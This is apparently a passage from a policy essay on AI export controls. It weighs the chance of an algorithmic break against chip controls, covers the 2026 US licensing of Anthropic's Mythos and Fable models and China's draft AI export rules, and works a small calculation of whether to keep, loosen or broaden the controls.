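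Judging by past cases, a break is more likely to be an efficient method that companies then scale up than one that makes chips unimportant. But there are only a handful of these cases, and Sutton's lesson is about which methods win in the long run, so a small laboratory could still find the next one first and lead for a year. Having more chips also doesn't automatically produce better models. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) calls scaling the foundation of the whole AI industry but warns that it is harder than people tend to think.

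### Governments begin to license models

If chips became a poor way to control AI, governments could try to control the models directly. The United States did so briefly in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

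Commerce exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the requirement four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of a new model (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The requirement's legal basis is uncertain. Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown, and an Anthropic customer has sued. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security also removed the control category for model weights that the diffusion rule had created, according to Morrison Foerster.

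China is moving in the same direction. In October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published draft export controls on AI technology and began requiring companies to register such exports in advance. The Chinese magazine *South Reviews* (2026) reports that the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if it took at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion weights or ranks among the world's ten best. The ranking test could still cover a very capable model that took little computing power to train. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect open models such as Kimi K3. It would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", which would matter most if data became the scarce input.

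Licensing models could help contain a secret breakthrough, because few people would have access to the model that used it, but it would not help contain a published method that anyone can run on a gaming graphics card.

### Keep, loosen or broaden the controls?

A small calculation shows how the choice depends on the chance of a break. Suppose a government plans for five years and expects that any break would come at the end of the second year. It counts one point for each extra month of lead that the United States holds for a year.

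- Keeping the current controls adds four months of lead until a break and nothing afterward. It costs 1.5 points a year in lost chip sales and friction with allies.
- Loosening them leaves one month of extra lead until a break and costs nothing.
- Broadening them means keeping the current controls and adding tighter equipment rules, security for laboratories and licenses for models. This costs another point a year and takes two years to work. After that, it adds one month if there has been no break and three months if there has.

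The four months lie between the two and five that the lag formula gave for the controls' effect. The other numbers are invented. If p is the probability of a break, the totals over five years are

keep = 12.5 − 12p, loosen = 5 − 3p, broaden = 10.5 − 6p.

| Chance of a break | Keep | Loosen | Broaden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 50 percent | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 90 percent | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

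Broadening the strategy is better than keeping the current controls once the chance of a break exceeds one in three, but only if the government starts early. If it waits for the break, the new measures work only in the fifth year. The three points they add then just offset the three they had already lost. The measures also have to suit the break that happens. If they are useless after it, keeping the current controls is better however likely a break is. That favors measures that would help against several kinds of break, such as protecting laboratories from theft.

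The result is even more sensitive to the cost of the current controls. If they cost three points a year instead of 1.5, loosening them is the better choice whenever there is any chance of a break. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about this cost, and forecasts about algorithms won't resolve it.

The costs and delays are real, but nobody can confidently convert them into points. Chinese buyers spent billions of dollars on H20s, which gives an idea of the sales at stake. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that Washington had spent over two years building and patching its chip controls. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule amid protests from industry and allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June without warning or any contractual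 remedy. It advises such countries to keep open models as a backup, and the best of those are mostly Chinese.

Keeping the controls is also easier to reverse than lifting them, because a government can allow chip sales later but can't recall chips already exported. That favors keeping the controls while the chance of a break is unclear, though customers who switch to Huawei in the meantime may not come back.

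### Signs of a break

The clearest sign of a public efficiency gain would be a model that matched the best ones on new tests with a hundredth of their training compute, without training on a stronger model's outputs. Other laboratories would have to reproduce the result. DeepSeek-V3 did not meet this standard because its drop in cost was close to the existing trend. A secret gain would be harder to spot. Outsiders might see one company's models jump ahead with no matching rise in its spending on chips, but hidden spending or a stolen model would look much the same.

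If compute had stopped helping, several laboratories would find that larger runs with their best methods no longer produced models that were better at useful tasks. One disappointing model wouldn't be enough to show this. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in early 2025, but OpenAI's pretraining improved rapidly a year later.

A move to different hardware would be obvious once a leading laboratory trained its main model on something other than today's digital chips. If experience became the limit on progress, companies would start competing harder for robots, laboratory time and expert data than for chips. Models' progress would also track the amount of useful practice more closely than total compute.

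The price of compute is the easiest sign to watch. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, summarizes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become ten or more times as expensive because advanced AI systems will put it to such valuable uses. A long rise in the price of renting chips would be evidence against most kinds of break. A fall would point to a break only if AI companies also cut their chip orders while their models kept improving, because a glut of new data centers would lower rents too. At the end of 2026 rents had just begun to fall, but the leading American laboratories' spending on compute was still growing fast.
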